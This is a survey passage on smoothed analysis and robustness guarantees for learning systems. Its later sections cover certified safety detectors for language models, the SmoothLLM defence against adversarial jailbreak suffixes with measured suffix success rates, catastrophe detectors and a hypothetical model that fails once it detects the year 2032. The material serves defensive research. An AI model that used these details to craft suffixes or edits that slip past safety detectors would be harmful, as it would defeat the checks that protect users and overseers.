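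The same gap appears when the learner predicts probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (Liu and Roy, 2026) studies forecasters whose loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The loss is 0.22 if that probability was 80 per cent, 4.6 if it was 1 per cent, and infinite if it was zero. The paper's learner therefore mixes a small uniform share into every forecast. When the labels follow some rule in the class, its regret again grows like √(T/α) for classes of moderate size. The paper also proves that for some classes this rate is essentially the best possible without knowing μ, although learners who know μ can do better.

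In *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, Chen and Yu (2026) obtain regret of order v + √((1/α − 1)vT), up to logarithmic factors, for numerical predictions with squared error. Here v is a numerical counterpart of the VC dimension. They prove a matching lower bound for linear predictors with at least two variables. When α = 1, the factor 1/α − 1 is zero and the regret of linear predictors grows only logarithmically with T. The algorithm is impractical and shows only that this regret is achievable, because it runs Hedge over (2T + 1)^T strategies, about 10^230 for a hundred rounds. Whether an efficient learner can match this regret remains open.

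### Weaker limits on the adversary

A density cap is a strong assumption that simple changes can violate. Suppose μ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the adversary shifts the mean to 1. The density relative to μ is then e^(x − 1/2), which has no upper limit, so the adversary is not α-smooth for any α. Yet the KL divergence, the average measure from the previous section, is only 1/2.

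Block and Polyanskiy ask how far the coupling survives under such average limits. It depends on how many draws from μ are needed before one of them can imitate a draw from P. Imitation is now only approximate, and they allow the probability of any event to be off by a small error. With an error of 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms except in the first line, the numbers are:

- about 2,300 draws if the density is at most 1,000;
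- about 10,000 if the average of (p − 1)² under μ is at most 1,000;
- about 10^30 if the KL divergence is at most ln 1000.

Block and Polyanskiy prove that these rates are essentially optimal. They also show that under such limits, learners given μ, including efficient ones, still have regret that grows more slowly than T.

A limit on total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and μ give to any event, is too weak. If the limit is 0.1, the adversary can draw from μ in 90 per cent of rounds and choose inputs by binary search in the other 10 per cent. A learner of thresholds then makes at least 50,000 mistakes in a million rounds, and the proportion of mistakes never falls.

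Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, find where the dividing line runs. They call a family of distributions *generalized smooth* if there is a base distribution μ and a function ρ such that

P(A) ≤ ρ(μ(A)) for every P in the family and every set A,

where ρ(z) tends to zero as z does. The α-smooth distributions have ρ(z) = z/α. If the average of p² under μ is at most K, one can take ρ(z) = √(Kz). A limit on KL divergence also qualifies, with a ρ that falls very slowly. Under the limit on total variation, ρ(z) never falls below 0.1, so the family does not qualify.

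They prove that every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against an adversary restricted to a given family of distributions if and only if the family is generalized smooth. They call this a "near complete characterization" in the abstract. The condition is necessary even if the learner's share of mistakes only has to tend to zero, on threshold-like classes, with labels that some rule in the class fits perfectly. If a family is not generalized smooth, there are infinitely many disjoint regions such that, for each one, some permitted distribution hits it with at least a fixed probability c. The adversary can put these regions in any order and play binary search among them, which succeeds in a share c of the rounds.

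In the other direction, a generalized smooth adversary behaves like an α-smooth one with α about z/(2ρ(z)), apart from a share ρ(z) of the inputs. The analyst can choose z to balance the two. When some rule fits all the labels, ERM therefore has regret of order

√(vTρ(z)/z) + ρ(z)T,

up to logarithms, without knowing the family. For ρ(z) = √(Kz), the best choice of z gives (KvT²)^(1/3). With the limit on squared density, this guarantee thus grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T.

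Knowing the family also helps here. Blanchard and colleagues count how many separate regions can each receive probability at least c under some permitted distribution. An α-smooth family has at most 1/(αc) such regions, or 1,000 for α = 0.01 and c = 0.1. The regret of a learner who knows the family depends on the logarithm of this number, while their bounds for learners who do not know the family grow as a power of the number.

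The theorem concerns families that leave every class of finite VC dimension learnable, but a particular class may be learnable under a weaker condition. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) shows that an adversary's family leaves linear rules learnable exactly when, in every direction, thresholds on the inputs' positions along that direction are learnable. For example, suppose an adversary may pick any circle of radius 1 centred in the unit square and must draw its input uniformly from that circle. The family is not generalized smooth, because there are infinitely many such circles, each has probability 1 under its own distribution, and any two share at most two points. But linear rules remain learnable, because any narrow strip of the plane contains only a small share of any circle.

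### Perturbing the inputs of the competing rule

The results so far restrict the adversary. Another approach leaves the data unchanged and makes the competing rule easier to beat. *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2024) applies this approach to ordinary learning from independent examples, where the obstacle is computation. *Agnostic* learning means coming close to the best rule in a class when the labels are arbitrary. It is believed to be intractable even for linear rules unless the inputs follow a convenient distribution.

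In *smoothed agnostic learning*, the learner must come close to

opt_σ = min E[ Pr[h(x + σg) ≠ y] ], over all rules h in the class,

where σg is Gaussian noise of size σ, as before. The learner trains on the original examples, and its own error rate is also measured on unperturbed inputs. Only the competing rule has to cope with noise. At σ = 0 this is the usual agnostic problem. When σ is enormous, the competing rule's input has almost nothing to do with the label, so there is little left to compete with.

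The guarantee is strong only if some good rule has a boundary away from most of the data. Suppose half the inputs are at 0.45 with label 0 and half are at 0.55 with label 1. A threshold of 0.5 makes no mistakes, and noise of size 0.01 moves an input across it less than once in three million times, so the learner must be nearly perfect. If the inputs are at 0.499 and 0.501 instead, the noise moves them across the threshold 46 per cent of the time. A learner can then satisfy the guarantee while erring on 46 per cent of the original inputs, even though a perfect rule exists.

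This concession makes learning much faster. An intersection of m half-spaces labels an input 1 if it satisfies m linear inequalities, as points in the feasible region of a linear program do. Researchers usually make this class easier to learn by assuming a *margin*, a minimum distance between the inputs and the competing rule's boundary. For inputs of length at most 1 and a fixed margin and accuracy, the best earlier agnostic algorithm took time exponential in m. Chandrasekaran and colleagues reduce this to m raised to a power of log m. Their proof uses the noise to show that a typical randomly shifted rule is close to a low-degree polynomial, which a computer can fit efficiently.

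Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, apply the idea to prediction in rounds against an adversary who may choose any inputs. An adversary using binary search still makes the learner wrong half the time, but its inputs converge on the competing rule's threshold. Once an input is within 0.0001 of that threshold, noise of size 0.01 puts it on the wrong side 49.6 per cent of the time. The competing rule then does almost as badly as the learner, so regret stays low. For thresholds on [0,1] and a million rounds, regret relative to this weaker competitor is about 2,000, ignoring constants, although the learner may make half a million mistakes.

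### Low regret and single decisions

A learner can therefore have low regret and still fail often. If the best rule in the class misclassifies a fifth of the inputs, a learner with zero regret also misclassifies a fifth of them. Even a learner with low regret and few total mistakes may offer no guarantee that a given decision is correct.

When α = 0.01, the halving learner for thresholds makes fewer than 28 mistakes on average in a million rounds. Its first threshold is 0.5. If the true threshold is 0.9, an adversary can draw the first input uniformly between 0.5 and 0.9, which makes the first prediction certain to be wrong. The density of this distribution is 2.5, below the cap of 100. The adversary can force a mistake this way in any round in which at least a hundredth of the interval lies between the learner's threshold and the true one.

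The adversary can also wait before forcing a mistake. Suppose it draws the first 900,000 inputs uniformly between 0.95 and 1, all with label 1. The learner makes no mistakes but learns only that the threshold is at most about 0.95, so it now predicts with a threshold near 0.475. The adversary can then make the next prediction wrong with certainty. In any single round, the only general bound on the probability of a mistake is ε/α, where ε is the base failure rate of the learner's current rule, and a bound on regret does not determine ε for that round.

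The total bounds the probability of a mistake in a round picked at random in advance, which is below 28 in a million here. This is useful when every mistake does about the same harm, as with spam. It is little help to a hospital if one wrong dose can kill a patient, because the adversary may choose when the mistake happens. The theorems also assume that the learner sees the correct label after each prediction. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it cannot use their labels to correct a cutoff that is too high.

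## Robustness requirements stated over random perturbations

A bound on regret limits the total number of mistakes, but not the chance that a given prediction is wrong. Researchers studying image classifiers have instead set standards for individual predictions, usually requiring a prediction to stay correct when the input changes slightly. *Adversarial robustness*, the worst-case version, requires it to stay correct under every change up to a given size. Networks trained to meet this standard tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. Robey, Chamon and colleagues proposed a weaker standard, *probabilistic robustness*, in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) and cited smoothed analysis as one of its precedents.

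### All but a fraction of the perturbations

Suppose h is a classifier, x is an input with correct label y, and δ is a random perturbation, for example one drawn uniformly from all changes up to a given size. The prediction at x passes with tolerance ρ if

Pr[h(x + δ) ≠ y] ≤ ρ.

(Here ρ is a fixed number, unlike the function ρ(z) in the previous section.) With ρ = 0.01, a classifier passes on a photograph of a cat if it recognises the cat in at least 99 per cent of the perturbed copies. Training aims to minimise the share of inputs on which the classifier fails this test,

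E[ 1[ Pr[h(x + δ) ≠ y] > ρ ] ],

where the probability is over δ and the expectation is over inputs and labels from the data distribution.

The inner probability is the failure rate after perturbation for one starting input. If this rate were at most ρ for every input, the classifier would have a smoothed guarantee, because the bound would hold for any input an adversary chose. Robey and colleagues require less, since they average over inputs from the data distribution. If 88 per cent of inputs meet the bound, an adversary can still start from one of the other 12 per cent, where the failure rate is above ρ.

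At ρ = 0, the classifier must be right on every perturbation outside a set of probability zero, which is nearly the same as adversarial robustness. As ρ rises, the classifier may err on a larger share of perturbations. For losses other than right or wrong, the quantity to minimise is the smallest u such that the loss exceeds u with probability at most ρ. At ρ = 1/2 this is the median loss, which can differ from the average loss even when the noise is symmetric, although the paper states that symmetric noise makes them equal. For example, a classifier that errs on 30 per cent of perturbations has an average loss of 0.3 but a median loss of zero.

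Robey's team calculated how much accuracy a linear classifier loses under the probabilistic standard when the data come from two Gaussian classes. For any fixed ρ above zero and up to 1/2, the classifier's lowest error rate under the standard exceeds the lowest possible ordinary error rate by an amount of order 1/√d. At ρ = 0, the excess does not shrink as d grows.

Suppose the perturbations fill a ball of radius r in 10,000 dimensions. An adversary can move an input the full distance r towards the classifier's boundary. A random perturbation typically moves it only about r/100 in that direction, and more than 0.023r only once in a hundred draws. If the requirement allows failure on a fraction ρ = 0.01 of perturbations, an input therefore needs about 1/43 as much clearance from the boundary as it would against an adversary. For this classifier, probabilistic robustness reduces accuracy little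 in high dimensions because the required clearance is so small.

### Training with CVaR

It is hard to minimise the share of failing inputs directly, because the loss jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the fraction of harmful perturbations passes ρ. Robey and colleagues therefore minimise an upper bound, the CVaR at level ρ. They apply it to the perturbations of a single image, so it is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of them, and a threshold η separates those losses from the rest. Training alternates between two steps:

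1. For each image in a small batch, draw M random perturbations and compute the losses. Raise that image's threshold η if more than a share ρ of the losses exceed it, and lower it if fewer do. Repeat several times with new draws.
2. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the average amount by which the losses exceed the thresholds.

With ρ = 0.1 and M = 20, about two of the twenty losses exceed the threshold, and only those affect the weights. Adversarial training has to search for the worst perturbation of each image, which is a difficult optimisation problem for a neural network. Finding the threshold is a convex problem, and the whole procedure takes considerably less computation than adversarial training.

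The experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and photographs of house numbers (SVHN). Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and the perturbations changed each value by up to 0.3 for MNIST and up to 8/255 for the other two. The table shows the percentage of test images that met each requirement. Adversarial training used the worst perturbations that a standard search could find.

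| Data | Training | Right without perturbation | Right on at least 99% of perturbations | Right on the worst perturbation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.4 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 84.4 | 82.3 | 47.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CVaR | 93.8 | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 94.4 | 89.4 | 2.7 |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 91.2 | 83.8 | 44.9 |
| SVHN | CVaR | 95.0 | 91.7 | 3.1 |
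| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.4 | 96.7 | 0.0 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 99.2 | 98.3 | 94.5 |
| MNIST | CVaR | 99.3 | 98.5 | 26.0 |

On CIFAR-10, CVaR training beat the next-best method at ρ = 0.01 by 5.65 percentage points and kept nearly all the accuracy of ordinary training. Perturbations that caused a mistake were rare around most images, but a search still found one for more than 99 per cent of the images. These results date from 2022 and are now mainly of historical interest.

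### Why more examples may not help

Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023) later showed, in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, that probabilistic robustness can be impossible for *proper* learners, which must return a rule from the given class, as ERM does. For every ρ below 1, they constructed a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn to this standard, however many examples it sees, with perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball. A finite VC dimension is enough for ordinary learning, so the difficulty comes from the robustness requirement.

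The construction starts with 3m inputs that all have label 1, spaced far enough apart that their perturbation balls do not overlap. Every rule in the class wrongly outputs 0 on a common region that fills exactly a fraction ρ of each ball, so every rule reaches the limit of the tolerance at every input. Each rule also outputs 0 on a tiny extra region in m of the balls, so it fails the test at those m inputs. The class contains one such rule for every choice of m inputs. Because each extra region belongs to only one rule, no two points can receive all four combinations of labels, so the VC dimension is 1.

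Suppose the data come only from the 2m inputs at which one hidden rule passes, and the learner sees m examples. Whichever rule it returns fails at m of the 3m inputs. The learner can avoid failing at inputs it has seen, but at least half of the unseen inputs also belong to the data, and it can't tell which. Averaged over the possible hidden rules, at least m/2 of its failures therefore fall on the 2m inputs in the data, a failure rate of at least a quarter, although the hidden rule never fails there. If a class contains such a family for every m, no sample size is enough. A learner allowed to return a rule outside the class could answer 1 everywhere and always pass.

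Robey and colleagues had proved a more encouraging result for particular classes. For any ρ₀ below 1/2, they found a class that needs on the order of log(1/ρ₀) examples at ρ = 0, but only a constant number when ρ is between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀. Together, the two results mean that relaxing the worst-case requirement makes learning much easier for some classes and leaves it impossible for others.

The construction depends on the sharp cutoff at ρ, where a tiny extra region changes the loss from 0 to 1. Raman and colleagues proved that ERM can learn every class of finite VC dimension if the loss instead changes gradually with the fraction of perturbations that cause errors. The CVaR bound that makes training practical meets this condition, because a classifier that errs on a fraction f of perturbations has a right-or-wrong loss whose CVaR is min(1, f/ρ), which rises gradually with f.

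### A random subspace of the network's features

A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers called *features*, and its last layer uses them to classify the image. A small change to the image can move the features a long way. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) models this with an adversary who can move the features any distance, but only within a random subspace, such as a random line through their current position. The adversary sees the subspace before choosing where to move, whereas in smoothed analysis the adversary acts before the random step.

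They proved that a classifier that must always answer is vulnerable to this adversary. If the classifier divides the feature space into two or more classes, then in at least one class the adversary can cause a mistake with probability at least 0.49 on 99 per cent of the examples. The result also holds with figures arbitrarily close to 1/2 and 100 per cent, and even if the adversary can only move forwards in one random direction.

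The proof uses a ball centred on the origin, large enough that recentring it on a typical example would barely change its contents. At least one class fills no more than half of this ball. For an example of that class, a random point in the ball has about an even chance of carrying a different label. When it does, moving the example in that random direction leads to a mistake. Bending the boundary to protect one class makes another more vulnerable. If the boundary is flat and the adversary can move both ways along a line, it can always cause a mistake unless the line is parallel to the boundary.

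A classifier that can abstain does not have to assign labels to empty parts of the feature space. The algorithm that Balcan's team analyses finds the nearest training example and returns its label if the distance is below a threshold τ; otherwise it abstains. To cause a mistake, the adversary must bring the features within τ of a training example from another class. If such an example is 10τ away, a random line through the starting point passes within τ of it with probability about 0.005 in three dimensions, but below 10^−500 in 512 dimensions.

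For a random line, the probability of a wrong answer is at most of order

m · (cτ/r)^(n−1),

where m is the number of training examples, n the number of features, r the distance to the nearest training example with a different label, and c a constant. The bound is useful only if τ is small compared with r. A k-dimensional subspace gives the adversary more freedom, which lowers the exponent to n − k. The subspace also need not be uniformly random. If its density is at most κ times the uniform density, the error bound grows at most in proportion to κ, just as 1/α multiplies the base failure rate for an α-smooth adversary.

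In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 512 features and an adversary restricted to a random line, a linear classifier misclassified 5.6 per cent of unmodified images, but the adversary could make it fail on every image. With τ = 2, the nearest-example algorithm gave wrong answers on 33.4 per cent of images under attack and abstained on no unmodified ones. Balcan and colleagues then deleted training examples too close to one with a different label.

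| Features | τ and minimum separation | Wrong under attack | Wrong on unmodified images | Abstentions on unmodified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned with labels | 2 | 4.8% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| Learned with labels | 3 | 2.8% | 1.9% | 10.6% |
| Learned without labels | 2 | 3.1% | 2.1% | 49.9% |
| Learned without labels | 3 | 1.2% | 1.1% | 33.4% |

The first row corresponds to an accuracy of 95.2 per cent under attack, but this figure counts every abstention as a success. The adversary can always force an abstention by moving the features far from all training examples. The guarantee therefore limits how often the system answers wrongly, but not how often it abstains.

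### Noise that the system adds itself

A developer can also add noise deliberately. In *randomized smoothing*, the system makes many noisy copies of its input, classifies each one, and returns the most frequent answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculated how far an adversary can move an input without changing that answer. If f is the original classifier, the smoothed system returns

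vote(x) = the class c with the highest Pr[f(x + σg) = c],

where σg is Gaussian noise of size σ, as before. The adversary changes x to x + δ, and the system then adds fresh noise that the adversary could not foresee.

With two classes, suppose f returns the right class on noisy copies of x with probability p. The adversary's move shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If we know nothing else about f, we have to assume the worst classifier consistent with p:

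1. The density of the shifted cloud relative to the original one depends only on the position along the direction of δ, and increases in that direction.
2. The worst f makes its mistakes where this ratio is highest. It is therefore right on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and wrong on the other.
3. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z, and Φ^−1 the inverse function. For f to be right with probability p around x, the boundary must be at distance σΦ^−1(p) from x.
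4. The move brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, the length of δ. The probability that f is right falls to Φ(Φ^−1(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The right class keeps its majority as long as this probability exceeds 1/2, which means that ‖δ‖ < σΦ^−1(p). With more than two classes, let p_A be the probability of the most frequent class and p_B that of the runner-up. The vote then stays the same for every move shorter than

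R = (σ/2) · (Φ^−1(p_A) − Φ^−1(p_B)).

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values of Φ^−1 are about 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. After a move of length 0.5, at least 91 per cent of the noisy copies still get the right answer. This lower bound falls to 63 per cent at length 1 and to one half at length 1.16.

Here the noise around x is a base distribution. A shifted Gaussian exceeds every density cap, so the bound ε/α does not apply, but the size of the shift still limits how much the failure rate can grow. A shift of length σ raises a failure rate of 1 per cent to at most about 9 per cent. This limit does not depend on the number of coordinates and requires no assumptions about f. Cohen and colleagues also proved that it is tight, because the classifier with the flat boundary has the stated probabilities and loses the vote just beyond R.

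This is a worst-case guarantee for a randomized system, not a smoothed guarantee for the original classifier. It covers every move shorter than R, but f itself may still be wrong at x + δ, or even at x. Suppose f misclassifies only a few tiny regions near x. An adversary can fool f by moving the input into one of them, but the vote hardly changes because noisy copies almost never land there. If f is right on 99 per cent of noisy copies of x, it passes the probabilistic test at x with ρ = 0.01, and its vote stays correct for every move up to 1.16, but f itself has no worst-case guarantee.

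The system can't calculate p exactly for a neural network, so it estimates a lower bound from samples. With σ = 0.5, if 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.23. If 100,000 copies agree, the radius rises only to 1.91. Cohen and colleagues let the system abstain when no class is clearly ahead, which keeps the probability of returning a class other than the true winner below a chosen limit. An adversary can force frequent abstentions by moving the input almost as far as the radius, which makes the vote close.

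Their 2019 results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, show how much accuracy the system loses in exchange for the guarantee. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly and for which it can prove the guarantee holds out to that radius.

| Noise σ | Accuracy on unmodified images | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
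| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

A perturbation of length 1.0 could change 1,000 pixels by 8 out of 255, or ten pixels by 80. Noise with σ = 0.5 is much larger, with a typical length of about 194 in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also hides the content the classifier uses.

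### Certificates for language models

Gaussian noise makes no sense for text, so certificates for language models count changed characters or *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify *safety detectors*, which give a request a score near 1 if it is harmful and near 0 if it is not. One kind of noise hides each token independently with probability q. Suppose an adversary changes t tokens of a harmful request. With probability q^t, the noise hides all t of them, and the detector then receives the same text as it would have without the change. If s is the detector's average score on noisy copies of the original request, its average score on the altered request is at least

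s − (1 − q^t).

Suppose s = 0.99, q = 0.9 and the detector flags requests that score at least 0.5. After six tokens are changed, the score is still at least 0.52, so the request stays flagged, but the guarantee does not extend to seven changes. With q = 0.5, the guarantee does not cover even one change. A useful certificate therefore needs a detector that recognises harmful requests when 90% of their tokens are missing.

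For other kinds of noise, finding the worst case is a knapsack problem in which one may pack a fraction of an item. Each possible noisy text is an item, whose weight is its probability given the original request and whose value is its probability given the altered one. The worst detector corresponds to the selection with total weight s and the lowest total value. To find it, one takes the items with the lowest ratio of value to weight first until their total weight reaches s, by the same reasoning as in the Gaussian case.

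Chen and colleagues also prove that, for the same score s, replacing tokens with random ones certifies at least as many changes as hiding them. With this noise, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 token substitutions on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. A detector based on the smaller model Llama-3-8B averaged 6.41 when the adversary could change only a padded region at the end. Both underlying models are now old. The certificates cover every substitution within the radius, but a simple paraphrase can change more than two tokens. The certificates apply only to the detector's score, because the team considers certifying a language model's own answers difficult in practice.

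*CluCERT* (2025) criticises certificates that rely on hiding words because the gaps destroy grammar and meaning, making the certificates ineffective against changes that preserve meaning. Its method filters the input and calculates the radius on the filtered text. Extending the guarantee to the text the user typed would also require knowing how the filter responds to altered versions of that text. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) proposes a hybrid form of smoothing for different kinds of perturbations.

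SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, changes random characters in N copies of a prompt, has the language model answer each copy, and takes a majority vote on whether the answers are harmful. It then returns an answer that agrees with the majority. Its certificate applies to prompts that end in an adversarial suffix, and assumes that the suffix is *k-unstable*, meaning that it fails whenever k or more of its characters are changed.

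Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two language models with seven billion parameters each, Llama2 and Vicuna. As more characters changed, the suffixes' success rate fell roughly exponentially, but not to zero. For one combination of model, suffix type and noise, they fitted the curve

0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

This gives a success rate of about 4.4 per cent after six changes and never less than 1.3 per cent. No value of k satisfies the original assumption on this curve.

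They therefore assume only that the suffix works with probability at most β after k or more changes, where β = 0 is the original assumption. If K is the number of random changes that land in the suffix, the probability a that one copy gets a harmless answer satisfies

a ≥ (1 − β) · Pr[K ≥ k],

and the vote blocks the suffix with probability

Σ C(N, t) · a^t · (1 − a)^(N−t), over all t from N/2 to N,

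where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the N copies.

In one example, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 24 at random. On average, about ten changes land in the suffix, and the probability that at least eight do is 0.863. With k = 8 and β = 0.05, a is at least 0.82, and a vote over ten copies blocks the suffix with probability at least 99.6 per cent. This figure applies to one submission of the prompt, not to repeated attempts.

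The value of β comes from experiments with known types of suffix. If an adversary found a suffix that still worked half the time after eight or more changes, the bound on a would fall to 0.43 and the guaranteed success of the vote to about 45 per cent. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that more robust suffixes need a higher k, and that the fitted curves may not carry over to other attacks or models. The mathematics that follows from the assumption is sound, but the assumption limits the adversary to suffixes like those already tested. Cohen's radius has no such limit, because it covers every move of a given length.

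### Who adds the noise, and when

In the next table, "chance" means randomness that neither the system nor the adversary controls.

| Requirement | Who adds the randomness | When | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed guarantee | Chance | After the adversary picks the input | Good expected performance of the unchanged algorithm, even for the worst input |
| Probabilistic robustness | Chance | After an input arrives from the data distribution | The unchanged classifier is right on all but a fraction ρ of perturbations |
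| Random-subspace guarantee | Chance | Before the adversary moves the features | A classifier that may abstain rarely gives a wrong answer |
| Randomized smoothing | The system | After the adversary moves the input | The vote stays the same for every move shorter than R |
| Smoothed safety detector | The system | After the adversary edits the request | The request stays flagged for every edit of up to a certified number of tokens |
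| SmoothLLM certificate | The system | After the adversary writes the prompt | The vote blocks the suffix with a stated probability, if the suffix is unstable enough |

A developer whose system adds the noise can check its distribution in the code, as solver developers can with their random shifts of the constraints. If the guarantee relies on noise from outside the system, someone must show that the noise occurs, and a user who uploads an exact digital file adds none. But outside noise requires no extra computation, whereas a vote over 1,000 noisy copies takes 1,000 runs of the classifier for every input.

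## What a smoothed specification of a learned system must assume

Running a classifier a thousand times on every input is expensive. A developer may prefer to run the system once and rely on limits to how other people choose its inputs. The corresponding specification is:

*The system fails with probability at most ε/α against any α-smooth adversary.*

To use a smoothed specification, the developer has to name a base distribution μ, define failure in a way that can be checked, measure the base failure rate ε, and justify a value of α. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) similarly divides robustness claims into a system, an environment and a property the system must have, with the adversary as the environment. Here μ and α describe the environment, and the definition of failure supplies the property.

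This specification is best read as a research proposal. The density cap comes from learning theory, where Blanchard and colleagues suggest it may be too strong an assumption. Methods for estimating a very small ε are also at the research stage. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, presents them only as a potential technique for limiting worst-case behaviour.

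### Naming the base distribution

A developer could take μ from records of past use or from a small trial with real users. But if μ excludes some kind of input, the specification offers no protection against failures on that input. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If every recorded request dates from before 2032, this failure has probability zero under μ. Once 2032 arrives, the real distribution violates the cap for every α.

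The developer can instead choose a μ that covers more than ordinary use. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests treating a red team, a group of people paid to look for failures, as a random process that produces inputs. One can then ask how likely that process is to find a failure, even if it has not found one yet. If 10 per cent of μ comes from the red team, anyone who chooses inputs the way the red team does is α-smooth with α = 0.1.

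Widening μ can require a much smaller α, though. If that 10 per cent is split equally among a thousand kinds of attack, each has a share of only 10^−4, so an attacker who uses only one kind requires α = 10^−4. The Alignment Research Center also warns that users may search for failures with more resources than the testers had, so their inputs may not resemble the red team's at all.

### Defining a failure that someone can check

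Testing for rare failures takes so many trials that a computer has to judge the results. The Alignment Research Center imagines a *catastrophe detector* that decides whether an action proposed by an AI system would cause large-scale harm. The detector must have a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, and a useful system must be able to operate while almost never triggering it. The center does not yet know how to build one. Existing studies use rougher checks, such as a second language model that scores how harmful an answer is.

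Under the density cap, an α-smooth adversary can make the failures that the detector misses up to 1/α times as likely. Let m be the probability of these failures under μ. The true failure rate can then reach (ε + m)/α, where ε now counts only the failures that the detector catches. If α = 10^−3 and one input in 10,000 under μ causes a missed failure, the adversary can raise the rate of undetected failures to 10 per cent.

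A detector that often misses failures can still be useful if it has some chance of catching each one. If it catches every kind of failure at least a tenth of the time, the true base failure rate is at most ten times the rate it records. The developer can correct for this by running ten times as many tests, but no number of tests will reveal a kind of failure that the detector always misses.

### How many clean tests are enough

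Suppose a system passes N independent tests on inputs drawn from μ. If its true failure rate were ε, the probability of this would be (1 − ε)^N. The largest ε for which the probability is still at least 5 per cent satisfies

(1 − ε)^N = 0.05, so ε ≈ ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N.

The developer can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, only that ε is at most about 3/N. To guarantee a failure rate of at most δ against an α-smooth adversary, the developer needs ε ≤ αδ, and so about 3/(αδ) clean tests. For δ = 10^−3 the numbers are:

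| α | Largest acceptable ε | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10^−4 | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 10^−5 | 300,000 |
| 0.001 | 10^−6 | 3 million |
| 10^−6 | 10^−9 | 3 billion |

A system that only just meets the requirement will probably fail this examination. With ε = 10^−6, it passes three million tests without a failure only 5 per cent of the time. A system needs a failure rate of about one in 58 million to pass with probability 95 per cent. The developer could plan a longer examination that allows one failure, which takes about 4.7 million tests.

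If the developer repairs the system after a test reveals a failure, the system also has to be tested afresh, because the earlier tests were run on a different system. Repeating the whole set of tests until one run shows no failures would also invalidate the 95 per cent figure, because even a bad system sometimes passes by luck.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

The number of random samples needed to see an event once grows like 1 over its probability, as *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) notes. Wu and Hilton tested whether other methods can estimate the probabilities of rare events with fewer samples in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used three small transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, with one, two and four layers. They counted it as a failure when the model ranked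 one particular token above the other 48,261 in its vocabulary.

They drew inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or random English words, in which every token was independent of the others. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probability of each output token. They then selected 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. Plain sampling with so few runs would almost always estimate the probability as zero.

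One family of methods, *importance sampling*, draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose an event has probability 10^−7 under μ, and the new distribution makes every input that causes it 100,000 times more likely. The event then occurs in 1 per cent of draws. Each occurrence is weighted by 1/100,000, so the average is still 10^−7. In general, the weight is the input's original probability divided by its new one.

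Wu and Hilton built the new distribution in two ways. The first uses gradients, which show how a small change to each input token would affect the target token's score, and adjusts the probabilities at each position separately. The second takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring replacements that raise the score. They adapted this second method from an algorithm for jailbreaking language models, which finds prompts that defeat a model's safety training.

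The other family, *activation extrapolation*, records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the event. It does not look for an input that causes the event. The better of the two versions splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turns n real activations into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 become about 4.3 billion.

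Both importance sampling methods gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and all the methods did at least slightly better than plain sampling. The method that treats positions separately did best on the smaller models, while the random walk did best on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton suggest that larger models depend more on interactions between tokens.

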